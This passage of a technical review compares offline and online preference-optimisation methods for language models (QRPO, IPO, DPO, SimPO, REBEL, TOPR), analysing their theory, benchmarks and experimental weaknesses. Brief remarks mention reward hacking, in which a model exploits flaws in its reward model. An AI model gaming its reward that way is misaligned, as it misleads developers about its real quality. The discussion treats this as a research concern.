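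In a second test, on summaries of Reddit posts, vBoN with N = 100 clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly matched it at high ones. A separate, larger reward model scored the summaries. Best-of-N sampling itself, which vBoN is trained to imitate, still did best in both tests.

BoNBoN can learn from responses generated in advance. It samples N reference responses to a prompt and trains the model to bring the difference in log-ratio between the best and the worst closer to its average value under best-of-N. For continuous rewards this average is (N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), or 29.3 nats at N = 11. BoNBoN also adds a term that trains the model to imitate the best response. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* reports high win rates with little change to other aspects of the output. But in Amini and colleagues' experiments,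 BoNBoN supplied only 4% and 7% of the undominated models, and its summaries got much worse at high temperatures.

### The link to IPO

IPO (identity preference optimisation) trains on pairs, yet under certain conditions its optimal policy is that of the quantile reward. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

L_IPO = (βΔ − 1)²

with Δ as in DPO. The loss in effect fits a reward to each response so that the winner of every pair scores 1 more than the loser. No reward can do this for all pairs at once, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A should score 2 more than C, while the loss asks for 1. The least-squares compromise gives each response its average result against all opponents, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. If p is the probability that the response beats a random one from the data, this average is 2p − 1.

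Tang and colleagues describe the fitted reward as p plus a constant. With a target of exactly 1, it is 2p plus a constant, which has the same effect as halving β. If each pair consists of two independent samples from the reference policy and the higher-scoring response always wins, then p equals R_q, so IPO at β = 0.2 has the same optimal policy as QRPO at β = 0.1.

Pairing the best response with the worst breaks these conditions, and so does using human raters who sometimes disagree. Their disagreement preserves some information about the size of reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response wins 73% of the time when its reward is 1 higher than the other response's and 95% of the time when it is 3 higher, whereas a noiseless ranking would treat both as certain wins.

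Even when the two methods have the same optimal policy, they differ on a fixed dataset, because IPO is as prone to likelihood displacement as other pairwise losses.

### Is the reward absolute?

QRPO trains on the rank of a response's reward, which is a comparison with the reference policy even though the loss needs no second training response. The rank discards the size of reward gaps, which REBEL keeps. Matrenok and colleagues present QRPO as a way to use absolute rewards, and argue that an absolute signal contains strictly more information than a relative one. This is true of the raw score, but the rank is a relative signal.

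Discarding the gaps between rewards is useful when they are unreliable. If a reward model mistakenly gives one response a score of 50 when ordinary scores lie between −2 and 2, raw-reward regression sets an enormous target for it. QRPO at β = 0.1 targets at most a tenfold increase in the response's probability. It still trains the model to make the response more likely, because ranking limits the damage from an error without correcting it. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their log-quantile reward is more robust to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward function, but they don't test this directly.

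The loss of information is more serious for rare, excellent responses. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's programs passes every test, while the others' pass rates are spread evenly between 10% and 20%. The correct program has a quantile of 1, and the best of the others has a quantile of 0.999. At β = 0.1, QRPO's optimal policy raises the correct program's probability by a factor only 1% larger than the runner-up's, and produces a correct program only about 1% of the time. With the raw pass rate as the reward and the same β, the optimal policy produces one over 80% of the time.

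The raw reward's policy also has a higher KL divergence on this prompt, at 5.2 nats compared with QRPO's 1.3. QRPO's optimum has the same divergence on every prompt, including prompts where all the responses are about equally good and their order is mostly noise. Raw rewards change the policy more on prompts where the gaps between rewards are larger. This helps when the rewards come from a test suite, whose scores mean roughly the same thing on every problem, but hurts when they come from a reward model whose scores vary in spread arbitrarily from prompt to prompt.

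Ranking can also understate how bad a response is. Suppose the worst 1% of the reference policy's responses are dangerous and the next few per cent are merely unhelpful. R_q gives both groups nearly the same reward because their ranks are close. With a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, the optimal policy for R_q still gives a dangerous response about once in 380 attempts. Best-of-2 has the same KL divergence but does so only once in 10,000 attempts, because both draws would have to be dangerous. The logarithm of the rank penalises the lowest ranks much more heavily. The difference matters less at β = 0.1, where even the plain quantile reward lowers the rate to about one in 210,000.

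Ranks also become less informative as the model improves. If nearly all of its responses beat everything the reference policy writes, they all have ranks close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest updating the reference policy between rounds of training.

### Different reward shapes at small β

The choice among R_q, log R_q and other increasing transformations matters less as β falls. Matrenok and colleagues prove this for smooth, strictly increasing functions of the quantile that have a finite value and a finite, positive slope at 1. Once β is rescaled to match the slopes, the KL divergence between any two of the optimal policies approaches zero as β falls.

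A small β concentrates the optimal policy on quantiles close to 1, where any smooth curve is nearly a straight line. R_q and log R_q both have a slope of 1 there, so their optimal policies converge as β shrinks, without rescaling. The KL divergence from the optimal policy for R_q to that for log R_q is 0.11 nats at β = 1, 0.035 at β = 0.1 and 0.0003 at β = 0.01. The inverse normal CDF is an exception because its slope at 1 is infinite.

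This convergence applies to the optimal policies, which real training may not reach. Two transformations with nearly the same optimum can still produce different gradients during training, especially for low-ranked responses.

### Repeated rounds of training

Matrenok and colleagues advise training in several rounds, arguing that N rounds at β lead to the same optimal policy as one round at β/N, as in the four-response example. In their derivation, each round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(R/β), so N rounds multiply them by exp(NR/β). This requires R to stay the same throughout, but a quantile reward changes when the developer recomputes the ranks against each new reference policy.

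If log R_q stays fixed at its original values, two rounds at β = 0.1 double the exponent from 10 to 20, which gives best-of-21. Recomputing the ranks between rounds gives best-of-121, because the second round takes the best of 11 responses that are each already the best of 11. Sessa and colleagues rely on this multiplication. Ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024, whereas fixed ranks would give only best-of-11.

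The plain quantile reward behaves similarly. The table measures every policy against the original reference policy, again assuming continuous rewards.

| Training at β = 0.1 | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 1.30 | 90.0% |
| Two rounds, original ranks | 2.00 | 95.0% |
| Two rounds, recomputed ranks | 3.49 | 98.9% |

After the first round, most responses have original ranks near 1, so their ranks differ little and a second round with those ranks changes little. Recomputing the ranks spreads them over the whole range from 0 to 1 again, so the second round has as strong an effect as the first. One round of QRPO would need β ≈ 0.011 to reach the same KL divergence, far below the 0.05 that the fixed-reward formula implies.

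Keeping the original ranks would make the formula valid, but a small set of original reference scores can't distinguish between responses that beat nearly all of them. Recomputing the ranks keeps the signal useful but moves the model away from its starting point faster. A developer who recomputes them can therefore expect each extra round to multiply the effective N, and needs a larger β or fewer rounds than the formula gives to stay within a given KL divergence.

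## QRPO against DPO, REBEL and SimPO on chat and code

Matrenok and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) compared QRPO on general chat and programming with three methods that train on pairs. DPO uses only the order of the two rewards, REBEL uses the difference between them, and SimPO uses the order but has no reference policy. QRPO had the best or joint best length-corrected win rate in all four chat comparisons, and it led on code. Most of its leads are small, and the detailed results are less favourable to QRPO than the headline ones.

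### Models, prompts and rewards

Matrenok and colleagues started training from Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT or Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which had both been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. They avoided finished chat models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct because further training on narrow data could raise these models' chat scores while making them worse at things the scores don't measure.

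| Dataset | Training prompts | Responses in the dataset | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air | 98,000 | best and worst of five from Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ArmoRM score |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | best and a random other one from a pool of models, including GPT-4 | ArmoRM score |
| LeetCode | 2,641 | one correct solution per problem | share of tests passed |

ArmoRM is a reward model trained to avoid favouring long answers. Magpie-Air's responses come from a stronger model than either starting model, while UltraFeedback's are generally weaker than the starting models' own. The LeetCode experiment used only the Llama model.

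### Six data settings and 225 runs

For chat, the pairs came from one of three sources: the dataset, the best and worst of six responses from the starting model, or two of those six picked at random. Each source was tried with and without an extra round of supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred responses, giving six settings. In every setting, each method was run with all nine combinations of three learning rates and three values of β.

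Each method had 225 runs. Chat accounted for 216 of them, from two models, two datasets, six settings and nine combinations. LeetCode had a single setting and accounted for the other nine. QRPO doesn't need pairs, but it trained on both responses in each pair separately, so all four methods saw the same number of responses in the same number of steps.

Each run made one pass through the data and saved five checkpoints. For each method, Matrenok and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest average reward on half of the held-out prompts, then reported rewards on the other half. The protocol is careful, and the equal tuning budget is a strength. They point out that the SimPO paper tried four times as many hyperparameter settings for SimPO as for DPO.

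Offline training still requires generating text for evaluation. Matrenok and colleagues found that DPO's training loss and its accuracy on pairs don't reliably predict how good a model's answers are, so they had to choose checkpoints by generating and scoring answers. For one method on one model and one chat dataset, 270 checkpoints each answered about 1,000 validation prompts three times, producing roughly 800,000 answers. A developer with one well-understood recipe would need far fewer.

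### AlpacaEval 2 and length control

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. For each one, a GPT-4 judge compares the model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the uncorrected win rate is the average result. The judge tends to favour longer answers, so a model can raise this number by writing more. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length and the difficulty of the question. Setting the difference in length to zero in the fitted regression gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

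The benchmark doesn't specify how to sample answers. Matrenok and colleagues used temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, while other groups have used greedy decoding or searched for the best temperature. Win rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the models are the same.

They also built a length-corrected version of the ArmoRM reward. Write L for the length of an answer, μ_L and σ_L for the mean and standard deviation of the reference policy's answer lengths on that prompt, and σ_R for the standard deviation of its rewards. Then

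R_LC = R − k σ_R (L − μ_L)/σ_L

where k is the slope of a straight line fitted to the trained model's own answers, with reward and length both standardised by prompt. If k = 0.2 and σ_R = 0.02, an answer 1.5 standard deviations longer than usual loses 0.006. If the model's longer answers tend to score worse, k is negative and the same answer gains reward from the correction.

### Chat results

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with uncorrected rates in brackets, all in per cent.

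| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 (10.8) | 18.1 (10.8) | 27.6 (21.6) | 27.2 (21.4) |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 23.0 (20.6) | 9.8 (7.5) | 25.3 (26.2) | 13.4 (10.2) |
| DPO | 47.7 (53.7) | 39.4 (34.3) | 42.1 (49.8) | 38.8 (39.0) |
| SimPO | 49.2 (49.6) | 47.0 (39.2) | 44.0 (49.9) | 38.8 (34.8) |
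| REBEL | 46.3 (45.5) | 39.5 (37.8) | 40.7 (46.5) | 31.5 (35.5) |
| QRPO | 50.6 (56.5) | 49.8 (65.6) | 44.4 (46.6) | 38.8 (36.7) |

All four methods improved greatly on the starting models, and the differences between them are mostly much smaller. QRPO's clearest lead is on Llama trained with UltraFeedback, where it beat DPO by 10.4 points and SimPO by 2.8. On Mistral, it beat SimPO by 0.4 points when trained with Magpie-Air and tied SimPO and DPO when trained with UltraFeedback. The table lists the untrained Mistral model twice, and its two scores also differ by 0.4 points.

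The standard errors are 0.1 to 0.4 points for the length-controlled win rates and about 1.7 points for most of the uncorrected win rates. Both kinds of rate come from the same 805 comparisons, so the smaller errors probably leave out much of the uncertainty. QRPO's 1.4-point lead over SimPO on Llama with Magpie-Air may well be noise.

QRPO's advantage is smaller on ArmoRM's own scores. On Llama with UltraFeedback, SimPO's average reward was 0.1539 and QRPO's was 0.1504. Correcting for length put QRPO ahead, 0.1556 to 0.1535. With Magpie-Air, the uncorrected rewards were about equal (0.1976 for SimPO and 0.1972 for QRPO), and the correction raised only QRPO's, to 0.2005.

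The length correction also influenced which model represented QRPO on Llama with UltraFeedback. Three candidates had nearly the same uncorrected reward on the validation prompts, and the one with the best length-corrected reward was selected. Its corrected reward rose from 0.1517 on the validation prompts to 0.1556 on the test prompts, a much larger increase than in its uncorrected reward. The candidate with the highest uncorrected reward had a corrected test reward of 0.1514, below SimPO's.

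### QRPO and DPO on the same data

The headline table compares each method's best model, and those models often come from different data settings. Comparing methods within the same setting is more direct. The next table shows QRPO's average ArmoRM reward minus DPO's on the test prompts, in thousandths and without length correction. For scale, the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air scored about 45 thousandths above their starting model.

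| Responses used for training | Llama, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | −2.4 | −0.1 | +1.4 | +4.3 |
| Best and worst of six | +2.7 | −6.3 | +1.7 | −1.5 |
| Random two of six | 0.0 | −11.5 | +2.0 | −10.9 |
| Extra fine-tuning, then dataset | +2.9 | −1.5 | +6.1 | +0.4 |
| Extra fine-tuning, then best and worst | −5.3 | −4.2 | −1.4 | −5.1 |
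| Extra fine-tuning, then random two | −11.7 | −8.3 | −0.7 | −19.6 |

DPO did better in 14 of the 24 cases and QRPO in eight, with the other two almost equal. Four of QRPO's wins come from UltraFeedback's own responses, where the comparison is uneven because DPO trained on GPT-4's preference labels while QRPO trained on scores from ArmoRM, the reward model also used to evaluate both methods. In the other 20 cases, both methods learned from the same reward model, and QRPO won only four.

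QRPO did worst on off-policy data, especially random pairs. For Mistral with UltraFeedback, none of its nine runs on random pairs produced a checkpoint that beat the untrained model, and none did after extra fine-tuning either. DPO, SimPO and REBEL improved the model in both settings.

This may be due to the small number of reference responses rather than a fault in the loss. The main chat experiments used only one or three per prompt in every data setting, and a separate experiment, described below, found that off-policy data need more. QRPO might have done better on off-policy data with twenty per prompt, but that would have required more sampling before training.

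### LeetCode results

The programming experiment started with supervised training on the dataset's correct solutions. The resulting model wrote 20 programs for each problem, which were randomly grouped into ten pairs. DPO and SimPO used only which program in a pair passed more tests, REBEL used the difference in pass rate, and QRPO used each program's rank among the 20. The figures below are the average share of tests passed, not the share of problems solved.

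| Method | Validation problems (%) | Test problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Supervised training on correct solutions | 21.5 | 18.8 |
| SimPO | 28.0 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 30.1 | 26.1 |
| DPO | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| QRPO | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to the absolute signal that the other methods lose when they convert rewards to preferences. The ranking of the baselines doesn't support this explanation well. REBEL keeps the size of each difference in pass rate, yet DPO did better by keeping only which response scored higher. QRPO also discards the size of these differences. The results fit equally well with the idea that comparing responses to the same problem is useful, but raw differences in pass rate are a poor training signal.

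QRPO's lead over DPO is uncertain. The two methods tied on the validation problems, and each half of the held-out set has only about 110 problems. If pass rates on single problems have a standard deviation of 40 points, an average over 110 problems has a standard error of almost 4 points. The error in the difference between two models is smaller because both are tested on the same problems, but a lead of 2.5 points could easily disappear on another set.

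The random pairing may also have put DPO and SimPO at a disadvantage. When both programs in a pair fail every test, a label that prefers one of them is noise. REBEL correctly uses a target reward difference of zero for such a pair. Ties affect QRPO too, since it gives every program the highest rank if all 20 score the same.

SimPO barely improved on the starting model. Its loss divides log-probability by length to stop chat answers from growing longer, which has no obvious benefit for code. Matrenok and colleagues also kept SimPO's chat values of β for this experiment, but raised QRPO's range by a factor of ten and REBEL's by a factor of one hundred.

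### How many reference responses QRPO needs

A separate experiment varied the number of reference responses, using Llama, Magpie-Air prompts and several values of β. When the training responses came from the reference policy, the trained model's reward rose steadily with the number of reference responses. When the training responses were Magpie-Air's own, one or three reference responses worked nearly as well as many.

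Matrenok and colleagues attribute the difference to the high ranks of a stronger model's answers. That explanation fits the preferred responses better than the rejected ones. In the preference dataset for which they report average ranks, rejected responses ranked near the middle, where a single comparison is least precise. Averaging the noise over 98,000 prompts may therefore matter just as much.

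The better data source depended on β. At β = 0.1, off-policy data needed relatively few reference responses to beat the dataset's responses, and its lead grew as more were added. At β = 0.003, the dataset's responses gave the highest reward in the experiment, and off-policy data needed many reference responses to come close.

The result at β = 0.1 is probably more relevant to large training projects. Meta trained its Llama 3 models with DPO at β = 0.1 over several rounds, with new samples from the latest model in each round, and Matrenok and colleagues argue that QRPO would fit easily into such a pipeline. Old reference responses could also serve as training data. But Matrenok and colleagues didn't run several rounds, and every QRPO chat model in the main comparison used a β of 0.003 or less.

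### Length bias

Matrenok and colleagues also report that QRPO and REBEL have less length bias than DPO and SimPO. They had each method's best Llama model trained on Magpie-Air answer the test prompts. For each answer, they plotted the implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio, against the answer's length relative to the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. Longer answers had higher implicit rewards for DPO and SimPO, although SimPO's answers were shorter overall. QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend.

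They conjecture that ArmoRM's scores resist length bias but that converting the scores to preferences brings the bias back. This can happen even when the labels follow the scores exactly. For example, if the longer response wins 60 of 100 pairs by 0.010 and loses the other 40 by 0.015, the average difference in score is zero, but 60% of the labels favour the longer response.

For QRPO, though, the conjecture doesn't match the training data. With one reference response per prompt, QRPO's rewards on Magpie-Air were all 0 or 1, so the loss didn't depend on the size of a win. Only REBEL trained on the actual scores. Something else, such as the choice of opponent or the stopping time, must have kept QRPO's trend flat.

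This measure can mislead, because longer answers tend to have higher implicit rewards even if training never favoured length. When a model samples an answer from its own distribution, each token adds an amount to the log-ratio that is zero or more on average, because that average is a KL divergence. Any model that has moved away from its reference policy should therefore show some upward slope, and the slope partly reflects how far the model has moved.

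QRPO may weaken the link between answer length and implicit reward and still produce a verbose model. On Llama with UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval's length correction lowered QRPO's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8% but raised the rates of the other three methods, probably because this QRPO model wrote much longer answers than GPT-4 Turbo. The ArmoRM length correction also suggests this, since it raises the average reward of a model with unusually long answers only if the longest of them tend to score worse.

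### What the best chat run was fitting

The QRPO model that scored 50.6% used β = 0.0003 with one reference response. The loss then has only two possible targets for the log-ratio, about +8 for a response that wins its comparison and about −3,300 for one that loses. A losing response of 500 tokens would reach its target only if the average token became nearly 800 times less likely.

Training can't have come close to this, because a losing response whose log-ratio has already fallen to −100 still gets 97% of the original downward push. The learning rate and the stopping time were therefore the main limits on how far the model moved.

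The selected checkpoint is consistent with this account, since it was the first of five, after about a fifth of the data. The winning QRPO model on Llama with UltraFeedback also came from the first checkpoint. DPO and SimPO peaked there too on Llama with Magpie-Air, so their performance also depended heavily on early stopping. The chat results show that QRPO's loss can train a good model, but they are weak evidence for the theory behind it, because the exact value of Z matters little when nearly every target is out of reach. The LeetCode run, with β = 0.01 and 20 reference responses, is a fairer test of the theory, though tied rewards break the assumption that rewards are continuous.

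### Repetition, tuning and missing comparisons

The paper's main text describes three seeds and reports standard deviations over them. According to the appendix, however, only the sampling of answers at evaluation was repeated, because repeating the training was too expensive. The total of 225 runs is also too small to include repeated training. The error bars therefore omit variation from the order of the data and the draw of reference responses. That draw could matter a great deal when a single reference response determines whether the reward is 0 or 1.

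The study used ArmoRM to provide the training rewards, select the chat models and compute the reported reward scores, so a method that exploits ArmoRM's mistakes would look good at all three stages. AlpacaEval 2 is a partial check because it uses a different judge, but it covers only short chat. The study did not test whether the chat models lost ability in mathematics, knowledge or safety. Matrenok and colleagues warn that training with a very small β may damage skills outside the training prompts.

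The methods had equal numbers of hyperparameter settings but may not have been tuned equally well. On Llama, DPO's smallest β, 0.01, performed best in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and data setting, so a smaller β might well have improved DPO. QRPO's smallest β performed best in only four of the 12, which suggests that its range, chosen after preliminary experiments on another chat dataset, suited it better. But QRPO's best Magpie-Air model on Llama used both the smallest β and the largest learning rate tried, so a wider search might have helped QRPO as well.

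The baselines DPO, REBEL and SimPO can't learn from single scored responses. Matrenok and colleagues left out DRO because it trains a second network and has no public implementation, KTO because it departs from the KL-regularised objective and had done worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier tests, and GRPO because it needs online data. These are reasonable choices for a study of simple offline methods that fit the optimal policy, but KTO and DRO are the obvious alternatives to QRPO for a developer with only one scored response per prompt.

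QRPO's developers produced all of these results. They released their training scripts, evaluation code and software environment, so others can check the comparison, but few have the NVIDIA GH200 hardware needed to reproduce the exact numbers. The most useful addition would be a run on the same responses that regresses on the raw ArmoRM score with a learned or estimated Z(x). The case for ranking over this alternative rests on a noise calculation for Gaussian rewards. Without this run, the experiments can't separate the benefit of ranking from the benefit of training on responses one at a time.

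## Offline and online training on the same rewards

In offline training, the developer fixes the responses in advance and doesn't have to generate them during training, but the model gets no feedback on the new responses it would write as it changes. Experiments that give offline and online training the same rewards or preferences have generally found that online training produces the better model. Much of this advantage remains when the developer refreshes the responses only occasionally.

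### Coverage

A dataset covers a policy π well if the distribution it was sampled from, μ, often produces the responses that π tends to produce. A common measure of coverage is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x). Guarantees for offline methods weaken as this value grows, and they disappear if π produces a response that μ never does.

To see why, split response A of the running example into two responses, A and E, each with a reference probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0. Z stays at 4.70. Suppose the dataset contains A, B and C with exact calibrated targets at β = 1, but lacks both E and the best response, D. All three policies on the right of this table fit the data perfectly.

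| Response | In the data | Reward | π_ref | π* | Second policy | Third policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 | 0.200 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| B | yes | 1 | 0.300 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| C | yes | 2 | 0.200 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| D | no | 3 | 0.100 | 0.427 | 0.157 | 0.000 |
| E | no | 0 | 0.200 | 0.043 | 0.313 | 0.470 |
| Average reward | | | 1.00 | 2.08 | 1.27 | 0.80 |

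The targets for A, B and C leave a probability of 0.470 for the other two responses, and the loss is zero however the model divides it between them. The third policy is worse than the reference policy. Knowing Z exactly doesn't determine the division, because it fixes only the total. In a real network, the division depends on how training generalises from other responses and prompts.

Online training would soon correct the third policy's main mistake. A model that writes E 47% of the time will often receive a reward of 0 for it, and training will make E less likely. But online training can't reward D until the model writes it, so it also has a coverage problem when the model almost never produces a good response. A dataset from a stronger model may contain such responses.

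In principle, responses from the reference policy cover QRPO's optimal policy well, since at β = 0.1 no response should become more than about ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. But a handful of samples per prompt often fails to cover it, because the optimal policy draws 63% of its responses from the top tenth of the reference policy's responses by reward, and six samples have a 53% chance of including none from that tenth.

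### Five explanations tested in 2024

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether coverage or something else explains the online advantage. They used four public preference datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair and served as the ground truth. Offline training applied the IPO loss to these pairs. Online training first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label new responses from the policy and applied the IPO loss to those. Both the policy and the smaller preference model were T5 models with 770 million parameters.

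On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training and had a higher win rate at a given KL divergence from the starting model. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Under both kinds of training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. The online advantage is surprising because the extra preference model learned from the same labels, so it added no new information about what raters prefer.

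To test coverage, Tang and colleagues saved every response and label from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. Training on this dataset in its original order reproduces the online run step for step. Training on the shuffled version worked little better than training on the ordinary offline data, except on general chat, where it came close to online training. Light shuffling did no harm, and performance dropped only with more thorough shuffling. So the dataset had to contain the right responses and also present them at roughly the time when the model was likely to write them.

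Better data didn't close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model. This conflicts with theory that predicts an improvement on whatever policy generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails because it assumes the data distribution gives every possible response some probability.

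Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies, even though they classified the pairs in the preference data no better than chance. Among the offline policies, accuracy on those pairs had little relation to the quality of their responses. These results count against another explanation for the gap, that offline policies are poor at identifying the better response, although the separate preference models did identify it more accurately.

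The last two tests changed the loss and the model size. Replacing IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair still left a gap between offline and online training on most tasks. With this loss, training on the shuffled online data matched online training, so coverage could explain the gap. With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap narrowed but didn't close, and on two of the three tasks tested, the shuffled data again gave better results than the offline data.

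Data close to the starting model still mattered. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from that model than when both came from later policies. Widening the difference in quality between the two responses didn't reliably help. The original datasets were hard to improve on, probably because the starting model had already learned to imitate both responses in every pair.

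These experiments used small, old models, and they reject coverage as an explanation for the gap mainly for IPO. Offline IPO also lowered the probability of the winning responses more than online training did (likelihood displacement), so the pairwise loss may have caused part of the gap. The imitation result suggests that a method without this weakness could depend more on coverage and less on the order of the data. Tang and colleagues didn't test this with a pointwise regression such as DRO.

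### What a separate preference model contributes

Online training uses a preference model, which offline DPO lacks. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained one from the same 2.8-billion-parameter starting model and on the same pairs as DPO. It estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the DPO policy did and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

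They attribute this to how each model represents a preference. A preference model reduces a response to one number, whereas a policy's preference depends on the probabilities of every token. In a test with randomly flipped labels, the policy could memorise all the labels, while the preference model stayed at chance. The preference model's lower capacity seems to keep it from fitting noise.

The offline method, DP3O, trains on preference pairs as DPO does, but softens the labels. If the preference model gives the preferred response a probability p of winning, the policy's target is α + (1 − α)p, where α is the weight of the original label. Setting α = 1 recovers the DPO loss. DP3O is close to the version of reward-aware preference optimisation that compares preference probabilities.

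The comparison with iterative DPO used about 4,700 prompts, with another reward model as the ground truth. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each on a new third of the prompts. In each round, the current policy generated eight responses to each prompt and was trained on the best and worst according to the preference model. For each share of the original preference labels flipped, the table gives the average of the win rates against the base model's answers and against the dataset's preferred answers.

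| Method | No labels flipped (%) | 30% flipped (%) | 45% flipped (%) | Training time without flipping (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, but without label noise it closes only half the gap. It does so in 42% less time. Iterative DPO collapses at 45% noise. New responses help only if the scorer can rank them, and each round trains the model further on a bad scorer's mistakes. In the earlier experiments on reward-aware preference optimisation, online training also lost its advantage when a learned reward replaced the true judge.

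This explanation matters less to a developer who already has pointwise rewards. Offline and online methods can then use the same scores, so any remaining gap between them must have another cause.

### Refreshing the responses every few steps

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same scorer for offline and online training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the copy of the model that generates responses received the latest weights: never in offline training, after every update in online training, and every 5, 10 or 100 updates in the settings between. They also ran GRPO, but only online.

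For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and DPO used pairs of one random correct solution and one random incorrect one. For chat, a reward model scored the responses, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics test sets and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

| Training | MATH-500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard |
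|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | not reported | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

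In mathematics, offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement (56% on MATH-500 and 44% on NuminaMath). Refreshing every 100 updates recovered the rest. The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.6 points on MATH-500 and about half a point on NuminaMath, so the online and refreshed versions are practically tied. On AMC23, the standard errors are four to seven points, which is too large to distinguish most of the methods.

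The offline mathematics run was also at a disadvantage because its reference policy stayed fixed, while the online and refreshed runs updated theirs with the model's new weights. Each update resets the KL penalty, so those models could move further from the starting model at the same β of 0.1. Part of their gain may therefore come from a looser penalty. Fixing the reference policy in the online run wouldn't have given a clean comparison either, because Lanchantin and colleagues found that this made responses more likely to become very short and less accurate.

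In the chat runs, the reference policy always stayed fixed, and offline DPO still achieved only 24% of online DPO's improvement on AlpacaEval 2 and 46% on Arena-Hard. Refreshing every 5 or 10 updates again recovered most of the difference, but refreshing every 100 made training too unstable. These runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes through the prompts. In online training, the improving model kept writing new responses to those prompts, whereas the offline responses all came from the starting model. The gap might be smaller with one pass through a large set of prompts, which is how Matrenok and colleagues trained QRPO.

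Online training on a chat reward also lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and math rewards together avoided this loss, and the model scored 57.3 on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report how offline DPO on the chat reward affected MATH-500, so it's unclear whether its smaller chat gain came with a smaller loss in math.

Occasional refreshes work, which fits the earlier finding that lightly shuffling an online run's data does little harm. Both results suggest that responses can be somewhat out of date, as long as the current model could still plausibly have written them.

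### Policy gradients on old responses: TOPR

Another approach keeps the policy-gradient update of online training and corrects it for old data. The basic method, REINFORCE, samples a response from the current policy and moves the parameters along R ∇log π(y|x). If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1, the update lowers the probability of each incorrect answer. This causes little trouble online, because the policy soon stops generating that answer. With a fixed dataset, training keeps using the same incorrect answer, and its negative weight makes the objective unbounded, as described earlier.

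The standard correction multiplies each update by the importance ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where π is the current policy and μ is the policy that generated the data. On average, this restores the online gradient if μ can produce every response that π can. But the ratio, like the similar correction in reward-weighted regression, can become extreme for long responses, and a few responses with very large ratios can then dominate training.

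Truncating the ratio at 1 limits this noise, but a correct answer that the model has become unlikely to write still gets a ratio near zero, so the model hardly learns from it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, which introduced TOPR in 2025, therefore truncates the ratio only for incorrect answers and gives every correct answer a weight of 1.

| Importance ratio π/μ | No correction | Full ratio | Truncated ratio | TOPR, correct answer | TOPR, incorrect answer |
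|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

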